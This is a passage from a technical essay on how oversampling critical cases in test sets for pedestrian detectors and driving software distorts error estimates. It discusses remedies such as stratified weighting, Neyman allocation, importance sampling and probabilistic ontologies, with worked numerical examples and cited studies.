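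A tester with equal numbers of dogs and cats would have measured 90%, which is close to the truth only because the two are about equally common in Germany. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) report in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* that combinatorial testing, which uses such equal numbers, proved insufficient in simple experiments. Wiesbrock adds that even a rough model of the frequencies worked significantly better. Equal numbers of critical and ordinary cases would be much further from the real frequencies, because critical cases may be thousands of times rarer.

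### Two detectors in the wrong order

Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 is a critical case, and a team builds a test set of 10,000 pedestrians in which 1,000 are critical. The team compares two pedestrian detectors. Detector A is better on ordinary pedestrians and detector B is better on critical ones.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pedestrians missed | 0.5% | 1% |
| Critical pedestrians missed | 30% | 10% |
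| Error rate on the test set (10% critical) | 3.45% | 1.9% |
| Error rate in operation (0.01% critical) | 0.503% | 1.001% |

A's error rate is 0.9 · 0.5% + 0.1 · 30% = 3.45% on the test set and 0.9999 · 0.5% + 0.0001 · 30% = 0.503% on the road. A therefore makes nearly twice as many errors as B on the test set but half as many on the road.

The test-set bound still holds. If detector A misses 345 of the 10,000 test pedestrians and detector B misses 190, the exact binomial calculation gives 95% upper limits on their miss rates of about 3.8% and 2.1%. When test items come from different distributions, as they do here, the limits apply to the mixture in the test. One in ten pedestrians in this test is critical, and no car will meet such a mixture.

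Both limits also lie above the true rates in operation, because both detectors do worse on critical cases. Someone who only wants a cautious upper limit for one detector could therefore use that detector's limit, provided there is good reason to think the critical cases are harder. But the limits don't help with choosing between the detectors, and a buyer who goes by the test score gets the one that misses twice as many people.

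Detector A has the lower error rate until critical cases make up about 2.4% of the test set, after which detector B does. A team that adds critical cases without a target share is therefore also choosing which detector ranks first, perhaps without noticing.

Public comparisons of driving software have this problem too. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) criticise the CARLA driving simulator's leaderboard for adding up failures in ordinary scenarios, critical scenarios and scenarios outside normal operating conditions, with no explanation of how the number of each kind relates to its frequency on real roads.

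A system that copes with hard situations may not cope with easy ones, although a common defence of testing mainly on critical cases assumes that it will. Detector B, for example, does better than A on the hard cases and worse on the easy ones. Li and colleagues looked for the same problem in complete driving software. They call one test more critical than another on the same road layout if it leaves the car fewer safe responses, all of which would also be safe in the easier test. They checked whether eight openly available autopilots that passed a critical test also passed the less critical ones, and most did not do so consistently.

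### Weighting errors by harm

B may still be the safer choice. Among a million pedestrians, A misses about 5,000 ordinary ones and 30 critical ones, while B misses about 10,000 ordinary ones and 10 critical ones. B therefore misses about 5,000 more ordinary pedestrians and 20 fewer critical ones. If a critical miss does more than 250 times as much harm on average as an ordinary one, B causes less harm in total.

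This is quite plausible. Many ordinary misses involve someone standing on the pavement, or last for a single image, whereas missing a child who has just run into the road can be fatal. But it isn't guaranteed, because the ordinary pedestrians also include people on a crossing directly ahead. Someone has to estimate the harm from both kinds of miss.

An enriched test set implicitly contains such an estimate. In the example, critical cases are 1,000 times as common in the test as on the road, and ordinary ones are about 0.9 times as common, so each critical miss counts 1,111 times as much as an ordinary one. Abrecht and colleagues describe this as a possible technique, in which safety engineers include severity by oversampling some data and undersampling others to create an "adjusted exposure".

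Read this way, the test error rates of 1.9% for B and 3.45% for A correctly show that B is safer whenever the true harm ratio is above 250. But the factor of 1,111 came from the number of critical cases the team happened to collect. If those cases had made up only 1% of the test set, the factor would have been 101 and A would have had the lower error rate, at 0.8% against 1.1% for B. It is better to measure the error rates on ordinary and critical cases separately and state the harm ratio openly, so that others can dispute it.

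Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues, in *What Does Really Count?* (2023), put explicit weights on the errors of a segmentation network. The usual score measures how well the predicted area of each class overlaps with the true area, and treats all pixels alike. Their version gives errors more weight if, for example, they are close to the vehicle, in a crowd or in a place where the predicted class is unusual. They also set penalties for confusing one kind of object with another, based on the severity of the injuries that could result. The largest penalty is for mistaking a person for drivable road.

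To see what difference this makes, they relabelled part of a person as road in the network's output for one image. The usual score was 60.67%, close to the single-image average of 61.47%, so it gave little sign of a dangerous error. The weighted score was 56.03%.

The weights are open to question, and Breitenstein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet found a generally accepted set of costs. Each criterion can raise an error's weight to at most four times its neutral value, and detector A would remain well ahead of B at a harm ratio of four.

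### Hand-picked cases

The mixture formula needs the error rate on a random draw from each stratum. Engineers seldom draw critical cases at random, so they may not know the error rate even within the critical stratum.

Suppose the critical cases are children behind parked vans. Half of them are mostly visible, and detector A misses 10% of these. The other half are mostly hidden, and it misses 50%. Its error rate on the stratum is 30%. An engineer who looks for dramatic images might choose 80% mostly hidden children and measure 42%. Another who avoids images where the child is hard to see might choose 20% and measure 18%. For a million pedestrians, they would predict 42 and 18 critical misses instead of 30. Correcting the share of critical cases in the test set won't remove this error.

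Real collections involve several such choices. For Waymo's long-tail data set, Xu and colleagues sorted recordings into eleven categories with rules that use automatic labels, such as detected objects, their tracks and their predicted movements. A pedestrian whom the labelling software missed can't trigger a rule about pedestrians, so the search may leave out some of the people who are hardest to detect. Human reviewers then removed scenes that didn't seem unusual enough. For one category, Spotlight, people selected challenging scenes by hand. Some cities appear only in the test set.

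The automatic part of this process could still support a statistical claim. A fixed rule run on randomly chosen recordings defines a stratum made up of everything the rule selects, and a random draw from the results is a fair sample of that stratum. The search also shows the stratum's share in operation, which for Waymo's rules was about 0.1% of the miles in the case study. The claim would still hold up after manual review if reviewers applied written criteria consistently. If they chose scenes without a rule, it wouldn't, because nobody could say which population the scenes represent or how common it is.

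Other collections include scenes for reasons unrelated to danger. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* added some ordinary intersection driving to its collection of rare scenes, because intersections offer more possible paths, which makes it easier to test whether a model follows instructions. This is sensible for that purpose, but the overall score then depends partly on how many of these scenes the collection includes.

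Another problem with very small hand-picked sets is that their scores describe the chosen images and can't establish how a network does on each type of case in general. Breitenstein and colleagues chose only three examples of each type of corner case, a term for unusual and potentially dangerous situations. Their network scored 80.23% on the full validation set and 74.12% on the corner cases. Scores by type ranged from 54.06% for changes of domain, such as different weather, to 80.12% for unusual objects.

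The scores for a few corner cases and for the whole set may not be comparable. The same network scored 80.23% on all the validation images pooled together but averaged only 61.47% when each image was scored separately. The number of images in a calculation evidently affects the result, so part of their difference could come from the size of the sets.

Automatically generated scenarios can be just as unrepresentative. Li and colleagues describe a tool called DoppelTest that produced 330 scenarios, 52 of which ended in accidents, for an apparent failure rate of 16%. Only 4 of the 52 were distinct, and the other 48 repeated them with changes that made no difference to the car under test. A manual analysis of 192 accidents from another tool, AV-Fuzzer, attributed 151 to the simulated vehicles around the car. A failure rate that includes those accidents partly measures how recklessly the other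 vehicles drove.

### Cases that an earlier model got wrong

Development teams collect images their current detector gets wrong and test the next version on them. This is a good way to check whether a particular fault is gone, but it exaggerates how much the new version has improved.

Suppose detector A misses 300 of 1,000 randomly drawn critical pedestrians, and the team keeps those 300 as a test set. The team then retrains the same network from a different random starting point. The new version also misses 300 of the 1,000, but only 150 of them are pedestrians A missed. The error rate on the saved test set therefore falls from 100% to 50%. The test set doesn't include the 150 pedestrians whom the new version misses but A found.

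The same effect makes comparisons between models unfair. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured it for language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used four existing test sets, including one in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. For each of 18 models, they trained simple classifiers on the model's internal representations and removed the questions these classifiers usually got right. They then tested separately trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining questions.

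The filtered test sets were much harder. On MNLI, most models scored between 80 and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest models. The ranking of the models also depended on which model had done the filtering. Nearly all the models that came from the same pretrained model as the filter dropped several places, and none of them moved up.

Phang and colleagues point out that some of the instability is expected, because when only very hard questions are left, all the models score close to chance and a few lucky answers can change their ranking. But chance doesn't explain why a model does particularly badly on questions selected using a closely related model.

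In two of the data sets, five people had labelled each question, and the filtering tended to keep the questions they disagreed on. Some of these may be genuinely difficult, while others may be ambiguous or have the wrong label. A collection of a pedestrian detector's failures will similarly contain dark shapes that annotators may have marked wrongly. If a litter bin is labelled as a person, a detector that correctly ignores it will get a worse score.

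These results come from language tasks, so the effect may be larger or smaller for driving. But the selection effect in the example with 300 pedestrians will appear in any task where two versions make partly different errors. Phang and colleagues don't reject such test sets altogether, but they advise testing a wide range of models and advise against judging the cases' difficulty with the same model that was used to select them.

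### Situations that look harmless

People choose critical cases by what looks dangerous to them, but a network may perform poorly on other cases. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, argue that the usual categories of corner cases consist of human examples and ignore the data a network learned from. A network trained on thousands of foggy streets may handle another one well but perform poorly at an unfamiliar type of crossing on a clear day. They therefore propose recognising corner cases by how they relate to the training distribution, which means that two networks with different training data can have different corner cases.

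The corner cases that Breitenstein and colleagues selected give this idea some support. Their images with unusual objects lowered the network's score by only 0.11 percentage points, and overexposure in one image had no visible effect on the network's output. These were only a few images, but the researchers expected them to be hard. Abrecht and colleagues likewise note that a rare case isn't necessarily difficult for a network, even if nothing like it appeared during development.

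The opposite mistake, classing a critical scene as ordinary, is more dangerous. Gottschalk and colleagues warned that accidents can begin in scenes that people would call harmless. In the mixture formula, these scenes belong to the ordinary stratum, where nobody is looking for them.

Suppose there is an unnoticed kind of situation that is as rare as the known critical cases, involving one pedestrian in 10,000, and detector A always misses the person. This adds 100 misses per million pedestrians, more than three times the 30 from the known critical cases. The 9,000 ordinary pedestrians in the test set would include about one such person on average, with a 41% chance of including none. Adding more known critical cases would not help find this fault. If the team kept the test set at 10,000 and made half of it critical, only 5,000 ordinary pedestrians would remain, and the chance of including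 no such person would rise to 61%.

### Scores that are too good

Adding rare critical cases to a test set usually makes a detector look worse than it is, because people add cases they expect to be hard. But it can also make the detector look better, if its error rate is lower on the added cases than on the rest.

The estimated error rate will be too low if the added critical cases are easier than ordinary ones. A team might stage critical scenes on an empty test track, where a dummy steps out in good light in front of a plain background. If a detector misses 0.2% of these dummies and 1% of ordinary pedestrians, a test set with 10% staged scenes gives an error rate of 0.92% instead of 1%. The team may also wrongly conclude that the detector handles real critical cases well, when it could miss them far more often than the dummies.

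Critical pedestrians can also be easier to see, because they are often close to the car and so appear larger in the image. Abrecht and colleagues warn that a test set with too many large, unobstructed objects gives an unreliable estimate of performance in the field. A test set that concentrates on people close to the car could have this fault even if every scene in it is critical.

Li and colleagues describe a test of driving software that a car can pass by luck. Two cars approach a merging point at the same constant speed, and the one under test should give way. The cars collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merging point at the same time. If their starting distances from this point differ by more than 10 metres, they won't collide even if the software ignores the other car. A test set full of such scenes would give a good score to software that ignores other cars. Li and colleagues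 therefore want tests in which the car fails unless it changes its speed.

When a test set has many strata, some can distort the measured error rate upward and others downward. For example, a team may add too many night scenes, which raises the rate, and too many staged scenes, which lowers it. The overall rate may still be close to the rate in operation by coincidence, but it might not be for the next detector.

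### Critical cases in the training data

A test-set bound stays valid when critical cases are added to the training data, but a training-set bound then applies to the mixture that includes those cases.

Enriched training also changes the probabilities that a network reports. Suppose a network estimates the probability that someone in the scene is about to run into the road. This is true of one scene in 10,000 in operation, but of one in ten in the training data. A network that has learned the training distribution well will give probabilities that are correct for that distribution. By Bayes's rule, the odds in operation are

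odds in operation = odds in training · (w₁/w₀) / (v₁/v₀)

where w and v are now the shares in operation and in training. With these shares, the odds in operation are the training odds divided by 1,111. If the network reports a probability of 50%, the odds are 1 to 1, and the probability in operation is only 0.09%. If it reports 90%, the probability is 0.8%. For the true probability to be 50%, the network would have to report 99.91%.

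Software that plans the vehicle's path may use these probabilities to decide when to brake, so uncorrected ones could make it brake far too often. The correction is simple if the added scenes look like the critical scenes on the road. If they are staged or simulated, the network may instead have learned to recognise the test track or the simulator, and dividing the odds by 1,111 won't correct for that. Abrecht and colleagues add that networks' confidence values are typically unreliable, and more so on data unlike the training data.

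More training on rare cases can also make a network worse at common ones. Abrecht and colleagues mention this side effect and note that tests may not reveal all of its consequences. They want developers to justify this extra training with evidence about its possible negative effects. Detector B could easily be detector A after further training on critical cases, with its error rate on those cases reduced from 30% to 10% and its error rate on ordinary pedestrians doubled.

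Measuring both changes requires two test sets. In a random test set of 10,000 pedestrians, A would miss about 50 and B about 100, a difference too large to be due to chance. But only about one of those pedestrians would be critical, which is too few to show that B is better on critical cases. In a random sample of 1,000 critical pedestrians, A would miss about 300 and B about 100, but this sample doesn't measure how either performs on ordinary pedestrians.

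*OpenLongTail* (2026) adds recorded and synthetic rare events to the training data of a driving model, and includes 10,000 randomly sampled driving trajectories among the training data it compares. Its main results are for long-tail events such as work zones, cyclists, uncommon vehicles and complex intersections. These results can show whether the added data helps in those situations, but finding out whether it makes the model worse in everyday traffic would take a separate test on ordinary driving.

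A team should draw its random test set before it searches the remaining recordings for training cases. The earlier detector misses 0.8% of pedestrians by day and 2.8% at night, so its risk is 1.0% in an area where 10% of pedestrians appear at night. If the team first moves all night recordings into the training data and then samples the test set from what is left, it will measure 0.8%. If it did the same with critical cases, the overall score would change too little to notice, but the test set would no longer contain any critical cases. The team should also keep synthetic variations of test scenes out of the training data, since they leak information about the test.

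Wiesbrock wants the training data to follow the operational frequencies as well, because unbalanced data leads to systematic distortions. This is reasonable if every error matters equally and the aim is the lowest average error, and it also helps keep the reported probabilities correct. But rare critical cases in their natural proportions have very little influence on what the network learns. If a critical miss does hundreds of times as much harm as an ordinary one, a developer can justify enriching the training data and use a representative test to measure the effect on average error.

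### The dispute over representative test sets

Wiesbrock says that critical and normal situations must enter the test set in proportion to how likely they are to occur. Abrecht and colleagues appear to give the opposite advice, since they accept test sets that are not i.i.d. samples of the domain.

Wiesbrock and Abrecht and colleagues mostly address different questions. Wiesbrock starts from a supplier's promise, for example that a system is 99.9% accurate. The customer takes this to mean accuracy where the system will be used, so the test has to reflect how often different situations occur there. Abrecht and colleagues start from the argument that a system is safe, which requires evidence about particular weaknesses that even a correct average can hide.

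Abrecht and colleagues also want trustworthy estimates of performance in the field, and Wiesbrock gives an example in which a correct average is not enough. A train's detection system is allowed to miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. Suppose it misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin once in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the system roughly meets the requirement on average, although it misses people with dark skin 200 times as often.

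Wiesbrock concludes that testers must show that the system meets the limit for each group separately. Within each group, other characteristics, such as clothing and weather, should occur at their natural frequencies. A small group would then need as many test cases as a large one, so the combined test set would no longer be a representative sample of the whole domain. Abrecht and colleagues essentially agree with him on this point.

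They differ more on what may go into a stratum. Wiesbrock's approach requires natural frequencies within each stratum too, so that the result is an error rate for that group in operation. Abrecht and colleagues also accept sets designed to test how a network reacts to novel situations, or whether it detects a pedestrian in one image and misses the same person in the next. Such tests can reveal a serious fault, but they don't measure how often errors occur on the road.

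Wiesbrock has the better argument whenever someone wants to quote an error rate. An overall rate has no meaning for the customer if the mix of cases in the test set is arbitrary. If testers know how often each kind of case occurs in operation, they can correct the result with weights, as he also proposes, but they can't do this for cases that someone chose without a rule.

His approach becomes impractical for very rare failures. One of his examples is a system that detects 99.9999% of people on the track, which allows one miss in a million. Suppose its true miss rate is half that. By his formula, measuring the rate precisely enough to support the claim would take about 7.7 million random test cases with people on the track. For the limit of one miss in 100 million, the zero-failure rule requires about 300 million cases without a miss in each group. He recognises that collecting this much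 labelled data usually takes a very long time, and suggests generating simulated tests. Relying on these would require evidence that the simulated people are as hard to detect as real ones.

Testing the two pedestrian detectors on 10,000 pedestrians in natural proportions would correctly show that A misses fewer people, but it would provide almost no information about the critical cases. A separate random sample of critical cases would show that B is much better at those. A company needs both results, and an estimate of harm, to decide which detector to use.

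*Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) tries to measure how representative a set of test scenarios is by comparing how often conditions occur in the set and in the intended area of operation. Nobody knows the frequencies in the area of operation exactly, so the paper uses Bayesian inference to account for the uncertainty. A low score for representativeness would be a serious reason to doubt an overall error rate estimated from the scenarios, but not a reason to object to a set built to find faults. A high score applies only to the conditions compared, so a test set can match the local weather and road types perfectly and still contain the wrong proportion of scenes with children behind parked vans.

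## Recovering a deployment estimate by weighting

A test set that overrepresents critical cases can still give a valid estimate of the error rate in use, provided the testers drew the items within each stratum at random and know how common each stratum is in operation. They can then weight each stratum's measured error rate by its share of operational cases instead of its share of the test set.

### The stratified estimator

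Suppose testers draw nₖ items at random from stratum k and the model gets a fraction r̂ₖ of them wrong. On average, r̂ₖ equals the true error rate rₖ. Putting it into the mixture formula with the operational shares wₖ gives

R̂ = Σ wₖ · r̂ₖ

On average, this equals the risk in use, however many items come from each stratum, as long as every stratum has some. The numbers affect only the precision. Each r̂ₖ has variance rₖ(1 − rₖ)/nₖ, and multiplying it by wₖ multiplies the variance by wₖ². The strata are sampled independently, so the variances add up:

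Var(R̂) = Σ wₖ² · rₖ(1 − rₖ)/nₖ

Take detector A from the earlier comparison. Its test set has 9,000 ordinary pedestrians, of whom it misses 45, and 1,000 critical ones, of whom it misses 300. Critical cases are one pedestrian in 10,000 in operation. If the team drew the 1,000 at random from all such cases, the rate of critical misses in operation is 0.0001 · 0.3, or 3 in 100,000 pedestrians. Its standard error is

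0.0001 · √(0.3 · 0.7/1,000) = 0.00000145

which is about 5% of the estimate. A plain random sample would need about ten million pedestrians to contain as many critical misses.

Oversampling critical cases reduces labelling but not driving, because a fleet still has to meet about ten million pedestrians to record 1,000 critical cases. If a filter can pick those out, annotators label 1,000 pedestrians instead of ten million. Staging the cases on a test track would reduce the driving too, but staged cases are not random draws from the stratum.

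The estimated overall miss rate is 0.503%, with a standard error of 0.074 percentage points. Ordinary pedestrians contribute about 500 times as much to the standard error as critical ones. To get a guaranteed upper limit, we can split the allowed 5% chance of error between the strata and calculate an exact binomial limit for each at 97.5% confidence. These limits are 0.67% for ordinary pedestrians and 33% for critical ones. Weighting them by the strata's shares gives limits of about 0.67% for the overall miss rate and 3.3 in 100,000 for critical misses.

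### How many tests each stratum should get

Adding one test to stratum k reduces the variance by about wₖ²σₖ²/nₖ², where σₖ is the standard deviation of the loss within the stratum, √(rₖ(1 − rₖ)). If this reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, moving a test from the second to the first lowers the variance. The variance is therefore lowest when the reduction is equal in all strata, so nₖ must be proportional to wₖσₖ. Jerzy Neyman published this rule in 1934.

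For detector A, the rule assigns only six or seven of the 10,000 tests to critical cases. Critical cases are so rare that even a large error in their miss rate hardly affects the overall rate, so there is almost no reason to enrich the test set if we want only the overall rate. To estimate total harm, we multiply wₖσₖ by the harm per miss. At the earlier break-even point, where a critical miss does 250 times as much harm as an ordinary one, about 1,400 of the 10,000 tests should be critical cases. The example's 1,000 critical cases would be the best number if a critical miss did about 170 times as much harm as an ordinary one.

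Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, compare Neyman's rule with plain random sampling and with sampling each stratum in proportion to its size. Proportional sampling never gives a larger variance than plain random sampling, apart from negligible terms, and Neyman's rule does at least as well as proportional sampling if the standard deviations are known. They tested the designs on an image classifier, using ten strata based on predictions of how likely the classifier was to be right. On some tasks, stratification improved precision as much as collecting ten times as many labels would have, but on others it made no improvement.

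Pedestrian detection is probably nearer the second case, because errors are rare in most strata. The earlier detector misses 0.8% of pedestrians by day and 2.8% at night, and 30% of pedestrians appear at night. For this detector, sampling in proportion reduces the variance by only 0.6% compared with plain random sampling, while Neyman's rule reduces it by 9%.

The rule also requires the standard deviations before the test, and if the guesses for them are wrong, it can do worse than plain random sampling. On one of Fogliato and colleagues' tasks, it assigned too few labels to the images the classifier seemed almost certain to get right, although its results there varied considerably. A driving team could make the same mistake by assuming that clear daylight scenes need hardly any tests.

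*TS-Neyman* (2026) describes a method that estimates the standard deviations during the test. At each step, it samples a plausible standard deviation for each stratum, given the results so far, and assigns the next label to the stratum where it would reduce the variance most if those values were correct. The sampled values vary widely for strata with few results, so those strata still get some labels. The exact limits above assume that the numbers of tests are fixed in advance, so a team that chooses them during the test needs limits designed for that.

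### When the shares are uncertain

So far we have treated the share of critical cases as known. Suppose it could be anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

| Share of critical cases | Overall miss rate | Critical misses per million pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.530% | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.503% | 30 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.500% | 3 |

The overall rate barely changes, but the rate of critical misses varies by a factor of 100, so the 5% sampling error hardly matters in comparison. Testing another 10,000 critical cases would not narrow that range, because the uncertainty is about how often such cases occur.

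The best source for the shares is a random sample of the fleet's own driving. Estimating a share of 1 in 10,000 with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 occurrences, or a million pedestrians. Each person in these images only needs a label for whether they belong to the stratum, not an exact position, and software can do most of this labeling.

However, the software will overlook some critical cases, and even a small rate of oversight matters when nearly all cases are ordinary. If people check 10,000 pedestrians whom the software classed as ordinary and find no critical case, the 95% upper limit on the share of overlooked cases is 3 in 10,000, which is three times the share we are trying to measure. Lowering the limit to a tenth of the share we are trying to measure would take about 300,000 checks that find no critical case.

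Outside statistics can help with common conditions. Weather services record how many hours it rains, but people walk less in the rain, so this figure has to be corrected to give the share of pedestrians in the rain. Police records count collisions, whereas the formula requires a count of all encounters, including those that ended safely. Where neither recordings nor statistics exist, engineers have to use judgement, and their estimates may well span a hundredfold range. Zhao and colleagues add that the shares change with new roads and roadworks.

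### Probabilistic ontologies

Wiesbrock proposes building the shares from a model of the operational design domain. He starts with an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur and their attributes. For his main example, a self-driving train, the list includes tracks, signals, weather and people, and weather has attributes such as wind, temperature and precipitation.

The next step is to divide each attribute into classes. For example, wind can be strong, moderate, weak or calm, and the radius of a curve can fall into one of several intervals. Every situation then belongs to exactly one combination of classes. Each combination serves as an abstract test case and is a stratum of the estimator above.

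Each combination also needs a probability. This is simple in Wiesbrock's example of dogs and cats. Three in seven of the animals are dogs, and he supposes that a third of dogs are black, so one picture in seven shows a black dog. For a railway, nobody could fill in a table of all the combinations, let alone maintain it. Wiesbrock therefore asks modellers only for the frequencies of each attribute by itself and for simple functions that describe how attributes depend on each other, such as lower temperatures in winter. An algorithm then calculates a full set of probabilities that fits both.

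Testers can now draw combinations at random according to these probabilities and turn each into a concrete test by choosing values within its intervals. Wiesbrock also gives formulas for the number of tests needed. Testers need about 3,100 tests to distinguish a true failure rate of 0.5% from one of 1%, with a 5% chance of each kind of wrong verdict.

Testers can also reuse old tests. They assign each old item to its class and multiply its result by the class's probability in operation divided by that class's share of the test set. The two testers who measured accuracies of 94% and 86% would both get the correct 90.7% this way. However, reweighting can make the estimate less precise. The first tester had only 100 pictures of dogs, so the 1,000 reweighted pictures are about as informative as 335 random ones. Wiesbrock notes that testers have to recalculate the significance of the results,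 and that every class with a non-negligible probability must contain some tests.

His method also rests on the hypothesis of uniformity, that the system is equally likely to fail throughout each class. Modellers should keep dividing classes until this holds. Even hand-picked items then give the right error rate for their class, but otherwise the items must be drawn at random. The class of children behind parked vans, from the earlier example, violates the hypothesis because detector A misses 10% of those who are mostly visible and 50% of those who are mostly hidden.

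Wiesbrock admits that engineers can hardly achieve such a division systematically, but argues that any approximation is better than none. Finer classes also make it harder to have tests in every class. Ten attributes with four classes each give more than a million combinations, and 10,000 tests can cover at most 1% of them. Testers can merge classes, but must then draw tests at random within each merged class.

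For critical cases, the dependencies between attributes are an even bigger difficulty. Suppose 1% of pedestrians are running children, 5% are next to a parked van and 10% appear at dusk. If these attributes are independent, one pedestrian in 20,000 has all three, but with other dependencies the share could be anything from zero to one in 100. Modellers can check the dependencies they assume against data for common combinations, but rarely for critical ones. A probabilistic ontology is therefore a good way to correct for too much rain or too many night scenes in a test set. For a rare combination, its main benefit is to make the assumptions explicit so that others can dispute them.

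### Importance weights

Speed, distance and brightness vary continuously, and cutting them into classes discards information. Importance weighting avoids the cuts. Let p(x) be the probability density of a scenario x in operation and q(x) its density in the test. The importance weight is

w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

Testers multiply each loss by the weight of its scenario and take the average. Its expected value is correct because q cancels:

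∫ (p(x)/q(x)) · ℓ(x) · q(x) dx = ∫ ℓ(x) · p(x) dx = R

The cancellation works only if q is above zero for every scenario that occurs in operation, because no weight can make up for a scenario that could never have been drawn for the test. For each value of x, the rest of the scene must also vary as it does in operation. If x is the distance to a pedestrian, for example, each kind of clothing, light and background must be as common at that distance in the test as in operation. Nobody can write down p for whole camera images, so meeting this condition again requires random sampling or a model.

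For a loss of 0 or 1, the variance of the estimate is

(E[w(X) · ℓ(X)] − R²)/n, for X drawn from operation

The variance of the weighted estimate increases with the weights of the failures. Suppose engineers describe each pedestrian in the road by t, the number of seconds before the car would reach them. In operation, t follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 seconds. To include more close calls, the engineers draw the test set from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 second. Each case's weight is the ratio of its density in operation to its density in the test set, which is 0.1 · exp(0.9t). The weight is 0.1 at t = 0 and about 810 at t = 10.

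About 37% of real pedestrians are more than 10 seconds away, but only one test pedestrian in 22,000 is. If the detector misses 1% of these distant pedestrians, those misses add 0.37 percentage points to the risk. A test with 10,000 pedestrians will almost certainly record no such miss, so its estimate will be too low. If it does record one, that miss will add more than 8 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate is correct on average, but its variance is infinite.

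A simple precaution is to draw some tests from the operational distribution. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) draw a fraction α of their tests from a distribution aimed at failures and the rest from the operational one. The weights in this scheme, called a defensive mixture, can't exceed 1/(1 − α). If the engineers draw 10% of their pedestrians from the operational distribution (α = 0.9), no weight is above 10, and about 370 of the 10,000 test pedestrians are more than 10 seconds away.

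The binomial limit doesn't apply to weighted losses, because they are no longer all 0 or 1. Dietrich and colleagues prove a replacement. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ Z̄ + √(2V · ln(2/δ)/n) + 7W · ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

Z̄ is the average weighted loss, V is the sample variance of the weighted losses and W is the largest possible weight. The last term of the bound can be large. With 10,000 tests, a maximum weight of 10 and 95% confidence, it is 0.86 percentage points even if no test fails, whereas the zero-failure rule would give an upper bound of 0.03% for the same number of random tests.

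The last term matters less when there are many simulations. Dietrich and colleagues ran a million simulated flights of a small drone that fails to hold its height in about 1.37% of cases. Their limit was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from the binomial calculation on ordinary random flights. The limit is tighter, but a failure rate above 1% isn't a severe test of a method for rare events. In a simulated braking task, their limit approached the true value much faster than the binomial one.

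Importance weights also become unstable when a test changes many parameters, because a scenario's weight is the product of many factors. If changing one parameter multiplies the average squared weight by 1.2, changing 100 independent parameters multiplies it by about 80 million. Liu and Feng give this as the reason most earlier importance-sampling tests of automated vehicles covered only short scenes with few other road users.

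### Reshaping a test set from inside the network

Neuron activations may give a rough picture of the operational distribution when nobody can describe it in words or densities. In *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift*, Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou (2023) record how strongly selected neurons respond while the network is in use. The vehicle stores only a histogram for each neuron, so the method doesn't require collecting or labeling images from the road.

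An optimisation program then looks for the fewest test items to remove so that the histograms of the remaining items match those from operation within a set tolerance. The engineers recalculate the error rate on the remaining items, which amounts to giving each removed item a weight of zero.

Cheng and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. They built a test set with too many sevens, eights and nines, and an operational set of 5,300 images with far fewer. Using 20 neurons near the network's output, the program usually found a solution within 15 minutes on a laptop. In most trials, reshaping the test set brought its mix of digits closer to the operational mix. This is encouraging, but they did not compare error rates, which the method is meant to estimate.

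The method is too coarse for critical cases. The tolerance in the trial was one percentage point per histogram bin, so a stratum that makes up 0.01% of operation could make up 1% of the reshaped test set, or disappear from it, without breaking the limit. Matching each neuron separately also doesn't ensure that combinations match, as in the example of children, vans and dusk. And if a network fails to react to a child, its neurons may respond much as they do to an empty street, so the histograms may not show that such children have become more common.

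### Situations nobody listed

Unlisted situations can bias the estimate, depending on where the tests come from. In the example with detector A, the ordinary stratum contains everything that isn't a known critical case, and the team samples it at random. An unlisted situation is therefore as likely to enter that sample as any other of the same frequency, and the overall estimate remains valid. If testers instead generate every scene from an ontology, they can never test a situation the ontology omits. When such situations make up a share u of operation, the true risk can exceed the weighted estimate by up to u.

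Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for estimating u, the share of operation that consists of kinds not yet seen, from a random sample. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the sample size. In the earlier example, there are a thousand rare kinds of situation, each involving one pedestrian in 100,000. About 90 of these kinds will appear exactly once in a random sample of 10,000 pedestrians, so the estimate of u is 0.9%. The sample will miss about 905 kinds, which together involve about 0.9% of pedestrians, so the estimate is close to the true figure.

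The estimate measures how much is missing, but not how well the detector performs on it. If the detector missed one in ten of these people, it would miss about 90 of them per 100,000 pedestrians, thirty times as many as it misses from the known critical cases. The only remedy is to keep sampling ordinary driving and add new kinds to the list as they turn up.

### Simulating rare events

A simulator can produce critical scenes on demand and calculate their probabilities under its own model, which makes importance weighting practical. Plain random simulation is cheaper than random driving, but it needs just as many trials to measure a rare failure. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) explains that the number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the failure probability.

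Adaptive importance sampling searches for a better test distribution in stages. The program runs a batch of simulations, ranks them by how close they came to failure, and adjusts the test distribution to make runs like the worst ones more likely. After several rounds, failures are common, and the program uses importance weights to compute the estimate from a final batch.

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, applied this to automatic braking. In their scenario, a car follows a vehicle that stops abruptly, and crashes if its camera-based detector misses that vehicle too many times in a row. They didn't trust simulated images, so they replaced the detector in the simulator with a perception error model, a small network trained on real images to predict from a vehicle's type, position and visibility whether the detector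 would find it.

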